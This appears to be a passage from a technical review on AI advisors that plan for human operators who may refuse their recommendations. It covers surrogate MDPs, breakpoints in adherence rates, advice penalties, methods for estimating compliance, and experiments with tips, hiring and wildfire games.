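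Hüyük and Doshi-Velez measure this kind of dependence with a *strategic link score*, the drop in the probability that a planner takes the first action when the later action becomes unavailable. In their example, the best planner always starts the plan but would never start it if the second step were blocked, so the score is 1. They also change the rewards so that the recommended action earns 1.5 at each decision and the habit earns 1. The best planner would then take the first action whatever came next, so the score is 0. An operator who follows only the first recommendation earns 2.5, which is still more than the 2 earned by following the habit at both decisions.

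They use the score to decide which recommendations to present together. In 100 randomly generated route problems, a simulated traveller can take certain shortcuts only after making preparations that cost a little, and never makes a preparation without advice. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez compare three ways of presenting the recommended preparations:

- If the traveller can choose any of them, the worst selection tends to be worse than no advice.
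- If the traveller has to accept all or none, the advice never does harm, but large gains require many changes at once.
- If the advisor groups only the linked preparations, the advice is safe and brings gains even to a traveller who makes few changes.

The simulated traveller always respects the groups, so the experiment does not show that grouping would make people follow through. A doctor who knows that two recommendations belong together can still refuse the second, but the warning might stop the doctor from starting a plan they do not intend to finish. The score also compares decisions two at a time, and Hüyük and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that it can miss a first step that prepares for either of two later ones.

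### When refusals help

Partial adherence can also do better than both full adherence and no advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet produce this case by raising only state 5's reward in the five-state example, from 0 to 2 per step, which makes it the best outcome. The habits and the original advice stay the same.

The return is still 8.10 for the operator alone and 8.19 under full adherence, because both lead to state 4. Following the advice once and refusing it once leads to state 5, where the return is now 16.29 if the operator follows first and 16.20 if the operator refuses first. At an adherence rate of θ = 0.5, the average return over the four paths is about 12.2. The average is higher than the return from either the operator alone or full adherence whenever θ is at least about 0.006 and less than 1.

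Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call this complementarity. The operator has a good habit for continuing the new treatment but never starts it, while the advisor recommends starting it but then gives the wrong advice on how to continue. In state 3, the advice is right and the habit is wrong. Each policy contains half of a good route, so switching randomly between them sometimes produces the whole route.

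This can happen only if the advice was not optimal, since no mixture can beat an optimal policy. For the same reason, complementarity is impossible if the operator's habit is optimal. In the example, the best policy starts the new treatment and goes on to state 5, for a return of 16.29. If the advisor recommended that route, and also recommended state 5 from state 3, the return at θ = 0.5 would rise from 12.2 to 14.2. A designer who finds that refusals improve results therefore has reason to look for better advice.

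The benefit also depends on when the refusals happen. If the operator decides once for the whole course whether to follow the advice, the return is 8.15 again and the complementarity disappears. In the mixture model, refusals help only by luck, because the model leaves out operators who can tell good advice from bad.

### Losses without limit

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use the harmful version of the example to prove a general result. For any adherence rate strictly between 0 and 1 and any number M, there is a problem in which recommending a policy that is optimal under full adherence gives, at that rate, a return at least M lower than the operator's own habit. The advisor could have recommended that habit, so ignoring adherence also gives a return at least M lower than the best advice for that rate.

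The proof moves the discount factor towards 1. The good outcome then becomes more and more valuable, while the benefit of the new treatment stays close to 0.1. With the corrected advice and an operator who follows 99% of recommendations, the numbers are:

| Discount factor | Return without advice | Change due to the advice | Change as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.10 | +0.01 | +0.1% |
| 0.99 | 98.01 | −0.87 | −0.9% |
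| 0.999 | 998.00 | −9.78 | −1.0% |
| 0.9999 | 9,998.00 | −98.88 | −1.0% |

The loss and the total it is taken from both grow without limit. As a share of that total, the loss approaches θ(1 − θ), which is 1% here and can't exceed 25% at any adherence rate. The original advice doubles these shares. Multiplying every reward by a million would also multiply the loss by a million, so a very large M is less alarming than it may seem. More importantly, the result holds for every θ below 1, so no rate short of full adherence is safe in every problem.

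In a summary for London Business School, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet warn of "catastrophic failure" even when operators seldom deviate. In the five-state example, that phrase fits the few patients who reach the bad outcome better than it fits the average result. The average can also fall sharply if a single refusal ruins a long plan. An operator who follows each recommendation with probability θ = 0.99 would complete only about 37% of 100-step plans.

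The result concerns a problem constructed to suit a given adherence rate, but a designer usually starts with a problem and wants to know how much adherence it needs. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any given problem, at least one policy that is optimal under full adherence remains the best advice down to some rate below 1. That rate is 0.989 in the five-state example and one third in Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's.

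The five-state example is also unusually harsh because its outcomes are permanent. If the bad outcome instead lasted one step before the patient reached the good outcome, abandoning the new treatment halfway would reduce the return by 0.81 instead of 8.10. The break-even point for the corrected advice would drop from 0.989 to 0.889, and the return at θ = 0.5 would be 7.94 instead of 6.12. As the discount factor approached 1, the loss would stay below a quarter of one step's reward instead of growing without bound.

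A worst-case result cannot show how many real problems combine a small gain, a permanent loss and a harmful habit. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's simulations, ignoring adherence reduces the return by at most about 13% of the best achievable return for machine repair and 7% for drug dosing. But past decisions may give a designer little warning. An operator who has never started the new treatment has left no record of how they would continue it, so the records show only a sound habit with a return of 8.10. To find the harmful habit, the designer would have to ask operators what they would do in situations that only the advice would create, or test them in those situations.

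## Computing the best advice for operators who may refuse

Finding the best advice for an operator who may refuse it is no harder than solving an ordinary MDP if the designer knows the operator's habits and adherence rate. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show this by treating refusals as part of the environment. They model the recommendation as the advisor's action, and its consequences include the chance that the operator does something else.

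### The surrogate problem

The method builds a new MDP with the same states and discount factor. For each recommendation *a* in each state *s*, it replaces the reward and the transition probabilities with weighted averages:

r′(s, a) = θ × r(s, a) + (1 − θ) × r(s, habit)

P′(next state | s, a) = θ × P(next state | s, a) + (1 − θ) × P(next state | s, habit)

If the operator's habit is random, the "habit" terms are averages over the actions in the baseline policy. Shani, Efroni and Mannor called this kind of problem a *surrogate MDP* in their work on programs that explore at random. The best policy for the surrogate is the best advice for the original problem.

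Take the three-day example again, with a doctor who gives a high dose every day out of habit and follows recommendations with probability 0.6. For a severely ill patient, the numbers become:

| | Reward that day | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a high dose | 10 | 1 |
| Giving a low dose | 20 | 0.7 |
| Recommending a high dose | 10 | 1 |
| Recommending a low dose | 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82 |

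Recommending a low dose is less rewarding than giving one, but less dangerous, because the doctor refuses the recommendation four times in ten. For a mildly ill patient, who stays mildly ill whatever the dose, recommending a low dose is also worth 16 a day.

*Value iteration*, a standard algorithm for MDPs, can now find the best advice. It gives every state a value of 0 and then updates all the values again and again with the rule

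new v(s) = the largest value, over all recommendations a, of r′(s, a) + λ × (average of the old v over the next states, weighted by P′).

Each round of updates looks one more day ahead, so a three-day course needs three rounds. The first round gives a mildly ill patient a value of 16, because nothing follows the last day. The second gives 16 + 0.99 × 16 = 31.84. The third round compares the two recommendations for the severely ill patient on day 1:

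- high dose: 10 + 0.99 × 31.84 = 41.52
- low dose: 16 + 0.99 × 0.82 × 31.84 = 41.85

These are the returns given earlier for doctors who decide afresh each day, and the low dose is again the better recommendation.

When a task has no fixed end, the rounds continue until the values barely change. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most λ. At λ = 0.99, about 690 rounds reduce the error by a factor of 1,000, which a computer can do quickly if there are few states.

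The same substitution works for adherence rates that differ between states or between actions. It also works for the general response distribution in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, if the designer averages over the actions people take after each recommendation. But the response must depend only on the current state and recommendation. If a bad recommendation on Monday makes a doctor more sceptical on Tuesday, the designer has to include that scepticism in the state.

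### How the best advice depends on θ

Repeating the calculation for other adherence rates gives the following returns. In every case the advisor recommends low doses on days 2 and 3.

| θ | Recommending a high dose on day 1 | Recommending a low dose on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.70 | 29.70 |
| 0.2 | 33.64 | 34.22 |
| 0.4 | 37.58 | 38.27 |
| 0.6 | 41.52 | 41.85 |
| 0.8 | 45.46 | 44.95 |
| 1 | 49.40 | 47.58 |

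The best advice changes only once, at θ ≈ 0.69. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that every MDP has a finite number of such breakpoints and that the same advice stays optimal between consecutive breakpoints. Above the last breakpoint, the best advice is the ordinary optimal policy. A designer therefore only needs to know which interval θ falls in.

If recommending the operator's own habit is best at one adherence rate θ, as in the five-state example, it is also best at every lower rate. Their paper also makes the stronger claim that recommending the habit is always best when θ is close enough to 0, but the table contradicts this. At θ = 0 all advice is equally good because nobody follows it, but at any rate above 0 a low dose for mildly ill patients improves on the doctor's habit.

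The return from the best advice never falls as θ rises. If θ increases from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, the advisor can give its old recommendation three quarters of the time and recommend the operator's habit otherwise. The operator then carries out the old recommendation with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, as before. The advisor can match the old return this way after any increase in θ, and different advice may improve on it. Since advice has no effect at θ = 0, the best advice never does worse than no advice.

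This argument requires that the advisor can recommend what the operator would have done anyway. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of a person who takes advice from an AI system. In that model, greater influence never handicaps the advisor if it can say "carry on as you were", but can do so if that message is missing. For example, a satnav that can only propose new routes might do more harm to drivers who trust it more.

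### Uncertain rates and uncertain habits

Suppose the designer knows only that θ lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that planning for the lowest possible rate gives the best guaranteed return. In the three-day example, this means recommending a low dose on day 1, which returns at least 41.85 for any θ in that range. Recommending a high dose guarantees only 41.52.

The result is convenient because a lower bound on θ is easier to obtain than an exact estimate. But the advice with the best worst-case result may not be the best on average. The cautious advice does 0.51 worse than the high dose if θ is 0.8, and only 0.33 better if θ is 0.6, so a designer who considers both rates equally likely should recommend the high dose.

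The designer may also be unsure about the operator's habits. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the problem can still be solved efficiently if the designer can specify a range of plausible habits separately for each state. The advisor then plans for the most harmful habits within those ranges. In the five-state example, a designer with no record of how operators continue the new treatment would have to allow for the habit that leads to the bad outcome and recommend the new treatment only at very high adherence.

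Habits can also change for reasons unrelated to the advisor. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) considers people who consult their own AI assistant before acting and may combine its answer with the advisor's recommendation. Old records of unaided decisions would then poorly predict what people do when they depart from the advice. The paper assumes that the advisor can predict the assistant's answer and allow for it.

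### What ignoring adherence costs in simulations

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet compare the best advice with the ordinary optimum in two simulated problems. In the first, a machine passes through eight conditions, the last a breakdown, and at each step the operator can wait or repair. A working machine earns 20 per step, a machine in normal repair 18, one in a long repair 10 and a broken one nothing. Under full adherence, the best policy is to wait in the first four conditions and repair from the fifth onwards. The second problem is the medical MDP described earlier, where the best policy is to give a low dose in the two mildest health states and a high dose in the other three.

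| Problem | Operator's habit | θ from which the ordinary optimum is the best advice | Largest loss from ignoring adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Always wait | 0.88 | 13.34% |
| Machine | Repair only after a breakdown | within 0.5% of the best from 0.35 | 4.01% |
| Dosing | Always a low dose | 0.82 | 6.52% |
| Dosing | Always a medium dose | 0.51 | 0.97% |
| Dosing | Always a high dose | 0.20 | close to 0% |

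The losses are shares of the return from the best advice, and they depend heavily on what the operator does after refusing. If the operator never repairs, a broken machine stays broken, but repairing after breakdowns limits the damage. Similarly, an operator who habitually gives high doses loses some reward on patients who need less, while one who habitually gives low doses undertreats the sickest patients.

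The simulated operators follow the mixture equation exactly, and the designer knows θ, the habit and all the transition probabilities. The percentages show how much a designer could lose by ignoring adherence if the model were right, but they don't measure actual losses in hospitals or factories. They are reassuring for designers whose operators usually follow advice, since at θ = 0.9 the ordinary optimum would lose at most 0.5% in any of the five cases. In the five-state example, however, even θ = 0.98 was too low to rely on the ordinary optimum. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend running this kind of test before putting an advisory system into use, which seems sensible because the test takes little computation and the results vary so much between problems.

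### Advising less often

The models so far leave out the fact that advice takes time to read and can be annoying, so the advisor may as well recommend something at every step. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) points out that resolving a disagreement with an AI system takes effort, so advice that the expert will probably reject is less worth giving. If following a recommendation would improve the result by 4, and the burden of reading it is equivalent to a loss of 1, the recommendation is worthwhile only when θ is above 0.25.

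Chen and colleagues include this in the surrogate MDP as a penalty β on every recommendation, so the reward for any action other than deferring to the operator becomes r′ − β. The usual algorithms then compute when advice is worth the penalty.

In the three-day example at θ = 0.6, advising a low dose for a mildly ill patient adds 6 to that day's reward. The low-dose recommendation on day 1 adds only 0.33 to the whole return. The best advisor therefore behaves as follows:

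| Charge per recommendation (β) | When the advisor gives advice |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.51 | All three days |
| From 0.51 to 6 | Days 2 and 3 |
| Above 6 | Never |

Chen and colleagues prove that in any state where the charged advisor still gives advice, giving that advice and advising optimally from then on is worth at least β more than giving no advice for the rest of the task. They suggest solving the problem for several values of β to rank states by how critical advice is there. The rankings are useful, but the guarantee is weak because most of the gain may come from later recommendations. On day 1 of the example, advising now and on both later days beats never advising by 12.15, but the first recommendation contributes almost none of that.

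Few users could say what β should be, so Chen and colleagues also let them set an *advice budget*, D, the average number of recommendations they are willing to receive during a task. In the example, the advisor skips day 1 if the budget is 2 and gives advice only on day 2 if the budget is 1. The two approaches are closely related mathematically, because β acts as the penalty on advice that keeps the advisor within the budget. The budget limits only the average, so a user may still receive more than D recommendations in a particular task.

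Chen and colleagues test the penalty on two simulated players of *Flappy Bird*, one that goes after stars and one that avoids walls. The map has mostly stars in the first stretch, mostly walls in the second and both in the last. With β = 0.3, the advisor gives advice where each player's habit is weak. It gives the star collector almost no advice in the first stretch and the wall avoider little in the second. Chen and colleagues also developed algorithms that learn θ as they go, so the designer doesn't have to know it in advance.

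In 2022, Jacq and colleagues proposed a related idea, the *lazy MDP*, to make learned policies easier to interpret. A lazy MDP includes an option similar to deferral, so its solution specifies in which states to act and what to do there.

Withholding some advice may also help keep operators attentive to the advice they receive. The charge β can represent that benefit, but only if someone has measured how frequent advice affects attention.

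### One simple tip

An advisor can also replace step-by-step recommendations with a single rule that people remember. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, developed a method for finding such rules and tested it on people. Their tips have the form "if this condition holds, take this action". For each recorded decision, the algorithm estimates how much following a given tip would have improved the long-run result. It then picks the tip with the largest total improvement.

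The calculation assumes that players adopt the tip, because Bastani and colleagues found it hard to predict adoption before offering one. It also assumes that a tip doesn't much change which situations players get into. This second assumption would be dangerous in the five-state example, where all the harm comes from a situation that the advice creates. Bastani and colleagues report that players' situations did not shift substantially in practice.

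Participants managed a virtual kitchen with a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and had to complete four burger orders in as few time steps as possible. A good player sometimes leaves a worker idle to wait for a task that suits them. In one version, 1,317 people played three identical rounds. In a harder version, 1,011 people played two rounds with the full staff and then four without the chef. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

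- no tip
- the algorithm's tip
- the tip that earlier players most often chose as the best
- a tip based on how often the optimal policy takes each action, regardless of how much the action matters.

In the harder version, the algorithm's tip was "Server should cook twice". This was counterintuitive because the server cooks slowly and participants had just learned to keep the server from cooking. The earlier players' tip was "Server should cook once", which was more intuitive but wrong.

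More people complied with the earlier players' tip, but the algorithm's tip worked better. Those who received the algorithm's tip needed an average of 37.1 steps in the final round, against an optimum of 34. In that group, 19% reached the optimum, compared with fewer than 1% in every other group. People without a tip took four rounds to reach the level the algorithm's group achieved in its first round. The gains were smaller in the easier version, where 35% reached the optimum with the algorithm's tip, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

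The compliance figures alone would have been misleading, because participants without any tip let the server cook once about as often as those who had been told to. Most participants who complied with that tip would therefore have done so anyway, and the corresponding θ was probably close to 0. The fourth tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", was part of the optimal policy, but participants who received it performed worse than those who received no tip. Plating comes at the end of the game, when it is too late to gain much, and the tip may have distracted players from cooking, which was the bottleneck.

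Compliance with the algorithm's tip more than doubled over the four rounds. People who received it also discovered other parts of the best strategy that no tip had mentioned. The surrogate MDP can't represent either change because it holds both θ and the operator's habit fixed. An advisor that planned for the low compliance of the first round might have stopped giving the tip before players learned how it helped.

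### Advice chosen because people will accept it

When adherence depends on the recommendation, a second-best option that more people follow can produce better results than the best one. Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020), in *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, asked whether people would want an app to recommend such an option. Participants chose between two screens for an advice app. One showed *goal-directed* advice, which works better for those who follow it, and the other showed *adoption-directed* advice, which more people follow.

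In one version, the goal-directed advice gave its followers a 90% chance of success, but only 15% of users would follow it. The adoption-directed advice gave its followers a 15% chance of success, and 90% of users would follow it. A milder version used 60% and 45% instead of 90% and 15%. Users who followed neither had a 1% chance of success. The scenarios were catching a flight, investing for retirement, training for a 5 km race and adopting a healthier lifestyle.

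Of the 817 participants in the analysis, 80.54% preferred the goal-directed advice. The share was 89.64% for catching a flight and around 74% for both the race and the healthier lifestyle. Preferences did not differ significantly between participants who answered as the app's developer, as a user or as someone judging which advice was more ethical. Dove and colleagues had excluded nearly half of the people they recruited, mostly for failing a test of their attention or their understanding of the probabilities.

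Many people who chose goal-directed advice said that the app is responsible for the quality of its advice and that users are responsible for whether they follow it. Those who preferred the other kind of advice often argued that it is better for many people to make some progress than for a few to succeed completely. Nobody gave that reason in the flight scenario, where partial progress is worth nothing.

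The choice in the experiment is easier than it looks because both kinds of advice produce about the same number of successes. Out of 1,000 users, 150 would follow the goal-directed advice, which works for 90% of those who follow it, and 135 would succeed. With the adoption-directed advice, 900 would follow and 135 would again succeed. In the milder version, either kind of advice produces 270 successes. If the few users who succeed without following any advice are included, the goal-directed advice produces slightly more successes in both versions. Participants therefore never had to give up many successes to offer the better advice, and the experiment can't show how many participants would have done so.

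People may object to an advisor that withholds the best option because it expects them to refuse. Their objection would be reasonable, because planning for the average operator can hurt the most committed ones. In the three-day example, an advisor that plans for θ = 0.6 recommends a low dose on day 1. A doctor who follows every recommendation then gets a return of 47.58 instead of 49.40. An advisor could avoid some of this by presenting both plans and explaining that one of them is better only for operators who follow it throughout.

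### Narrowing the choice

A designer can also restrict refusals instead of predicting them. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that removes the worst options. An AI agent scores every action, and the system rescales the scores so that the worst action has 0 and the best has 1. The person may then choose any action whose score is within ε of the best. Every action is available at ε = 1, and practically only the highest-scoring one is left at ε = 0.

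For example, if the scores are 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0, ε = 0.1 leaves two actions and ε = 0.4 leaves three. The system also adds a small random bonus to the scores of all actions except the best, so an action just outside the limit is sometimes allowed. Average performance therefore changes smoothly with ε, which makes a good setting easier to find because a search algorithm can test a few values, discard the ranges that do badly and look more closely at the others.

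Straitouri and colleagues tested the system on 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out one burning tile, and fire could spread from the others to their neighbours. A burning tile went out by itself after three steps. The system greyed out the burning tiles that the player was not allowed to choose. The researchers varied ε from round to round. Players earned more if they scored in the top 10%.

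The AI agent alone did much better than people alone. At the best setting of ε, around 0.1, people using the system scored 29.65% better than people alone and 2.31% better than the agent. The reward is minus one point for every tile that catches fire, so the first figure means roughly 30% fewer tiles lost. Narrowing the choice stopped people from making serious mistakes, and they apparently chose better than the agent among the options it rated almost equally.

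The gain over unaided people is large, but the gain over the agent, though statistically significant (p = 0.01), is much less certain to matter. The researchers identified the best ε from the same games in which they measured its benefit, which tends to exaggerate a small advantage. A hospital or fire service would also have to decide whether a 2% improvement on full automation justifies the cost of a human operator. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy task and used the same ε in every state.

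### The price of losing the override

Participants in Bastani and colleagues' study could ignore their tip, but the wildfire players could not choose a greyed-out tile. Restricting choices this way is most useful when a plan fails if the operator abandons it halfway. If the system in the five-state example allowed only the right next step after the new treatment, everyone who started the treatment would reach the good outcome. The return would be at least 8.10 at any adherence rate, and the designer would no longer need to know θ precisely.

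But a restriction also prevents correct overrides. For example, the doctor who asks about lunch needs to give the 100 patients who skipped it a lower dose than the records justify. If the AI system gives that dose a low score, a small ε removes it from the list, and all 100 patients receive too much insulin even though the doctor knows they need less.

Straitouri and colleagues mention a doctor's conversations with patients as the sort of information that could make people valuable in their system. Their game did not test this, since the agent's input was the state of the game, which the players could also see. A larger ε would give operators more room to act on such information, but it would also let more mistakes through. The best value therefore depends on how often operators have information that the system lacks, and a designer who tunes ε in a simulator without such information will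 probably give operators too few options.

Milder restrictions are possible, such as a cap on the number of overrides or a non-binding list of options. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested such lists by showing some participants treatment options to consider and others options to avoid. The list of options to avoid had little effect overall. But when it wrongly included a high-quality plan, the share of participants who chose the plans on the list fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Most of those who had favoured these plans followed the bad advice, although they were free to override it.

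## Estimating the adherence rate

The calculations so far assume that the designer knows both θ and the operator's habit. In practice, the designer usually has to estimate both using only a log of what the advisor recommended and what the operator did.

### Agreement and adherence

The easiest figure to take from such a log is the agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the recommendation. As explained earlier, it includes matches that would have happened without advice, which have probability b:

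agreement = θ + (1 − θ)b.

Suppose operators act as recommended 70% of the time, but would have done so half of the time without the advice (b = 0.5). Then 0.7 = θ + 0.5(1 − θ), so the adherence rate θ is 0.4. Out of 100 decisions, operators follow the advice in 40 and act out of habit in the other 60, 30 of which happen to match the advice. Agreement is close to adherence only when b is near 0, as with a sudden climb that a pilot would be very unlikely to begin without a collision warning.

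Now suppose that the operator has one fixed habitual action in each case, and that it matches the recommended action in half of the cases. In those cases the operator does the same thing whether they follow the advice or refuse it. A match is certain at every value of θ, so it provides no evidence about θ. This is a form of censoring, because the data don't show how the operator responded to the advice. Only the other half of the cases are informative. If the operator takes the recommended action in 20 of those 50 cases, the estimate of θ is 20/50 = 0.4, as before.

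A long log may therefore contain little evidence. The table shows how many decisions a designer needs to estimate a true θ of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05.

| Share of cases in which habit matches the advice (b) | Designer knows only the average b | Designer knows which cases match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 336 | 192 |
| 0.9 | 2,256 | 960 |

Censoring can also prevent the advisor from correcting a wrong estimate. In the five-state example, the new treatment is worth recommending only if θ is above 0.989. Suppose an operator's true rate is 0.995 but the advisor starts with an estimate of 0.9. The advisor will recommend the usual treatment, which is what the operator does anyway. Every decision will then match the advice, so none will show that the estimate is too low.

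### Recording the decision before the advice

Laboratory studies often observe adherence directly by having participants make a decision, showing them the advice and then letting them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice, 20 of which used this procedure. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices or crowd workers.

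Eight of the experiments reported the agreement rate, and eight reported a *switch fraction*, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Neither equals θ. If 50 of 100 first decisions already match the advice and participants change 20 of the others to match it, the agreement rate is 70%, the switch fraction is 20%, and θ is 40% (the 20 changes divided by the 50 initial disagreements).

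According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), recording a first decision also lets researchers compare the assisted decisions with the best possible combination of what the person and the AI system each knew. The paper adds that participants who have a prediction of their own won't simply anchor on the advice.

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the advice is useful in a laboratory, but it is a problem for a designer who wants to know θ on a busy ward. A doctor who sees the recommended dose first may never form an independent judgement. In the soldier-spotting experiments, people relied too much on the aid when they saw its result first and too little when they saw it after judging for themselves. A two-step experiment may therefore underestimate how often people follow advice that appears straight away.

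### Showing the advice at random

Random assignment removes the need to ask for a first decision. The advisor computes a recommendation in every case but shows it in a random half of them. The share of decisions that match the hidden recommendations gives b. If 50% of decisions match the hidden recommendations and 70% match the visible ones, showing the advice raises agreement by 20 percentage points, and θ is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

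McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, use ideas from causal inference to set out what such comparisons can reveal. Their main example is a manager who decides whether to hire an applicant. The advisor can recommend hiring, recommend rejection or make no recommendation. For each applicant the manager has three *potential decisions*, one for each of these possibilities, but only one of them ever happens. With two possible decisions and three possible messages there are eight combinations, which McLaughlin and Spiess sort into four types:

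| Type | After advice to reject | Without a recommendation | After advice to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | same decision | same decision | same decision |
| Comply | reject | either | hire |
| Defy | hire | either | reject |
| Change | the opposite of the unadvised decision | either | the opposite of the unadvised decision |

They then assume *monotonicity*, meaning that advice to hire can only turn rejections into hires, and advice to reject can only turn hires into rejections. This rules out the Defy and Change types. Two facts now describe the manager's behaviour for any applicant: what they would do without a recommendation, and whether they comply. The result looks much like the mixture model, with θ as the share of cases in which the manager complies, except that compliance may depend on what the manager knows about the applicant.

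Under this assumption, a designer could find θ without knowing b by recommending "hire" or "reject" at random. Suppose managers hire 70% of applicants after advice to hire and 30% after advice to reject. They would hire 30% and reject another 30% whatever the advice. The remaining 40% depend on the advice, so θ = 0.4. But if some managers defy advice, the comparison gives only the difference between the compliance and defiance rates. The same percentages could come from 50% who comply and 10% who defy.

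Hiding advice and randomising its content can also give different estimates even when nobody defies the advice. Suppose managers would hire half of the applicants on their own. They accept 40% of recommendations to hire someone they would have rejected, but 80% of recommendations to reject someone they would have hired. Hiding some of the advice gives a θ of 0.4 for advice to hire and 0.8 for advice to reject. Randomising the advice gives only the average of the two, 0.6. Random advice is also much harder to justify in hiring or medicine, because the designer would believe much of it to be wrong.

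#### A hiring experiment

McLaughlin and Spiess tested their approach on 1,083 people recruited online, who each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used the applicant's personality type. Both determined whether the applicant was good. Someone who used either piece of information perfectly would have been right 76% of the time.

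Participants were randomly assigned to one of four algorithms or to no algorithm. Those without an algorithm made the correct decision 69.5% of the time. Those whose algorithm recommended the decision most likely to be correct given the personality type were right 76.2% of the time. Another algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would ignore it for engineering applicants, who were always good, so its advice was tailored to the other roles. Participants who used it were right 81.6% of the time.

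Participants departed from 19.7% of the first algorithm's recommendations and 25.6% of the second's. They saw the same applicants and were randomly assigned to an algorithm, so a rate measured with one algorithm may not carry over to another. Of the 961 participants who received recommendations, 376 gave a wrong answer to at least one question about how their algorithm worked, and the differences between the algorithms were clearer among the rest.

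A company that is about to introduce an advisor has only records of unaided decisions. It can estimate b from these records, but McLaughlin and Spiess show that it can't identify compliance from them. They suggest assuming that people comply more readily where they would otherwise make a mistake, and then choosing the advice with the best worst-case result. This is a strong assumption about human judgement, and the company can't test it with these records.

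### Predicting individual compliance

A designer who has data on past recommendations and responses can also predict compliance for each person and recommendation. Bang and colleagues' route system learned to do this from 200 days of choices by simulated drivers, who faced a penalty for ignoring the recommendation and chose with some randomness.

The researchers used 60% of the data to train a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts trips into groups of similar trips, using features such as origin, destination and route length. The tree's prediction for a trip is the share of drivers in its group who complied, and the forest averages the trees' predictions. A planner needs accurate probabilities, and the 86% accuracy mentioned earlier is weak evidence of that. Bang and colleagues provided more useful evidence by plotting predicted against actual compliance rates,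 and the two were close at most points.

The forest predicts agreement rather than adherence, because the data show only whether a driver took the recommended route, not why. This doesn't matter for predicting congestion, since a car takes up the same space whatever the driver's reason. But treating agreement as adherence would overstate how much the advice influences drivers.

Bang and colleagues then used the predictions to choose routes on a grid of 16 junctions, with 1,200 vehicles an hour for each of 12 pairs of origins and destinations. Total travel time, in the paper's own units, was as follows:

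| Route advice | Total travel time |
|---|---|
| Drivers always comply | 0.0922 |
| System knows the true compliance probabilities | 0.0944 |
| System uses the forest's predictions | 0.0945 |
| System wrongly assumes full compliance | 0.0947 |
| No advice, drivers minimise their own travel time | 0.1631 |

Coordinated advice cut travel time by about 42%, but predicting compliance improved on assuming that everyone complies by only 0.2%. Even perfect knowledge of compliance would have brought hardly any further gain in this network. Bang and colleagues expect a larger benefit in more complex networks and with more varied drivers, and they may be right.

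A forest trained on old choices also goes out of date. If real drivers lost confidence in the recommendations after a few bad detours, the forest would keep predicting their earlier behaviour until someone retrained it.

### Learning during use

An advisor can also update its estimate of θ while it gives advice. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) adapts Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Q-learning estimates the return from taking each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, so it does not need a table of transition probabilities.

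Ordinary Q-learning values the next state as if the best action will follow. Faros and colleagues instead use a weighted average like those in the surrogate problem:

θ × (value of the best action) + (1 − θ) × (value of the operator's habit).

Their estimate of θ is a running average that counts each followed recommendation as 1 and each habitual action as 0. This works only if the designer knows the operator's habit and the habit is a single fixed action in each state. If the operator sometimes chose the recommended action out of habit, that choice would be indistinguishable from following the recommendation.

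Faros and colleagues tested the method on a simulated shop that orders stock and on the machine-repair problem of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet. The operators were also simulated and followed 70% of the recommendations. The method earned more than either ordinary Q-learning or the operators' habits, but at adherence rates below 50% it was only slightly better than the habits. Faros and colleagues also prove that the method converges to the best advice if the learning steps shrink over time. The proof does not apply to the simulations, which used a constant learning rate of 0.9.

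The running average adapts slowly if the rate changes, because it weights all observations equally. Suppose an operator follows 90% of the first 1,000 recommendations and 50% from then on. After another 1,000 recommendations, the estimate is still 0.70, and it takes 7,000 recommendations after the change to fall to 0.55. If each new observation had a fixed weight of 1%, the estimate would reach 0.55 after about 200 recommendations, but it would then keep fluctuating, typically by three or four percentage points, even if the operator's behaviour stayed the same.

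#### Lane changes

*AI Recommendation Systems for Lane-Changing Using Adherence-Aware Reinforcement Learning* applies this method to a 300-metre stretch of a four-lane city freeway in CARLA, a driving simulator. The advisor receives the position, speed and lane of the car and five surrounding vehicles, and recommends moving left, moving right or staying in lane. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a neural network estimates the values that ordinary Q-learning would store in a table.

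CARLA's autopilot played the part of the driver and followed recommendations with probability 0.5. Left to its habit, the simulated driver changed lanes only when traffic was slow. After 3,000 training episodes, the results were:

| | Driver's habit | Advice from ordinary learning | Advice that allows for adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time (seconds) | 38.83 | 35.05 | 34.65 |
| Average speed (km/h) | 23.47 | 29.56 | 31.02 |
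| Penalty for unnecessary lane changes | 29.50 | 22.69 | 3.29 |
| Penalty for driving too close to others | 150.78 | 198.62 | 179.17 |

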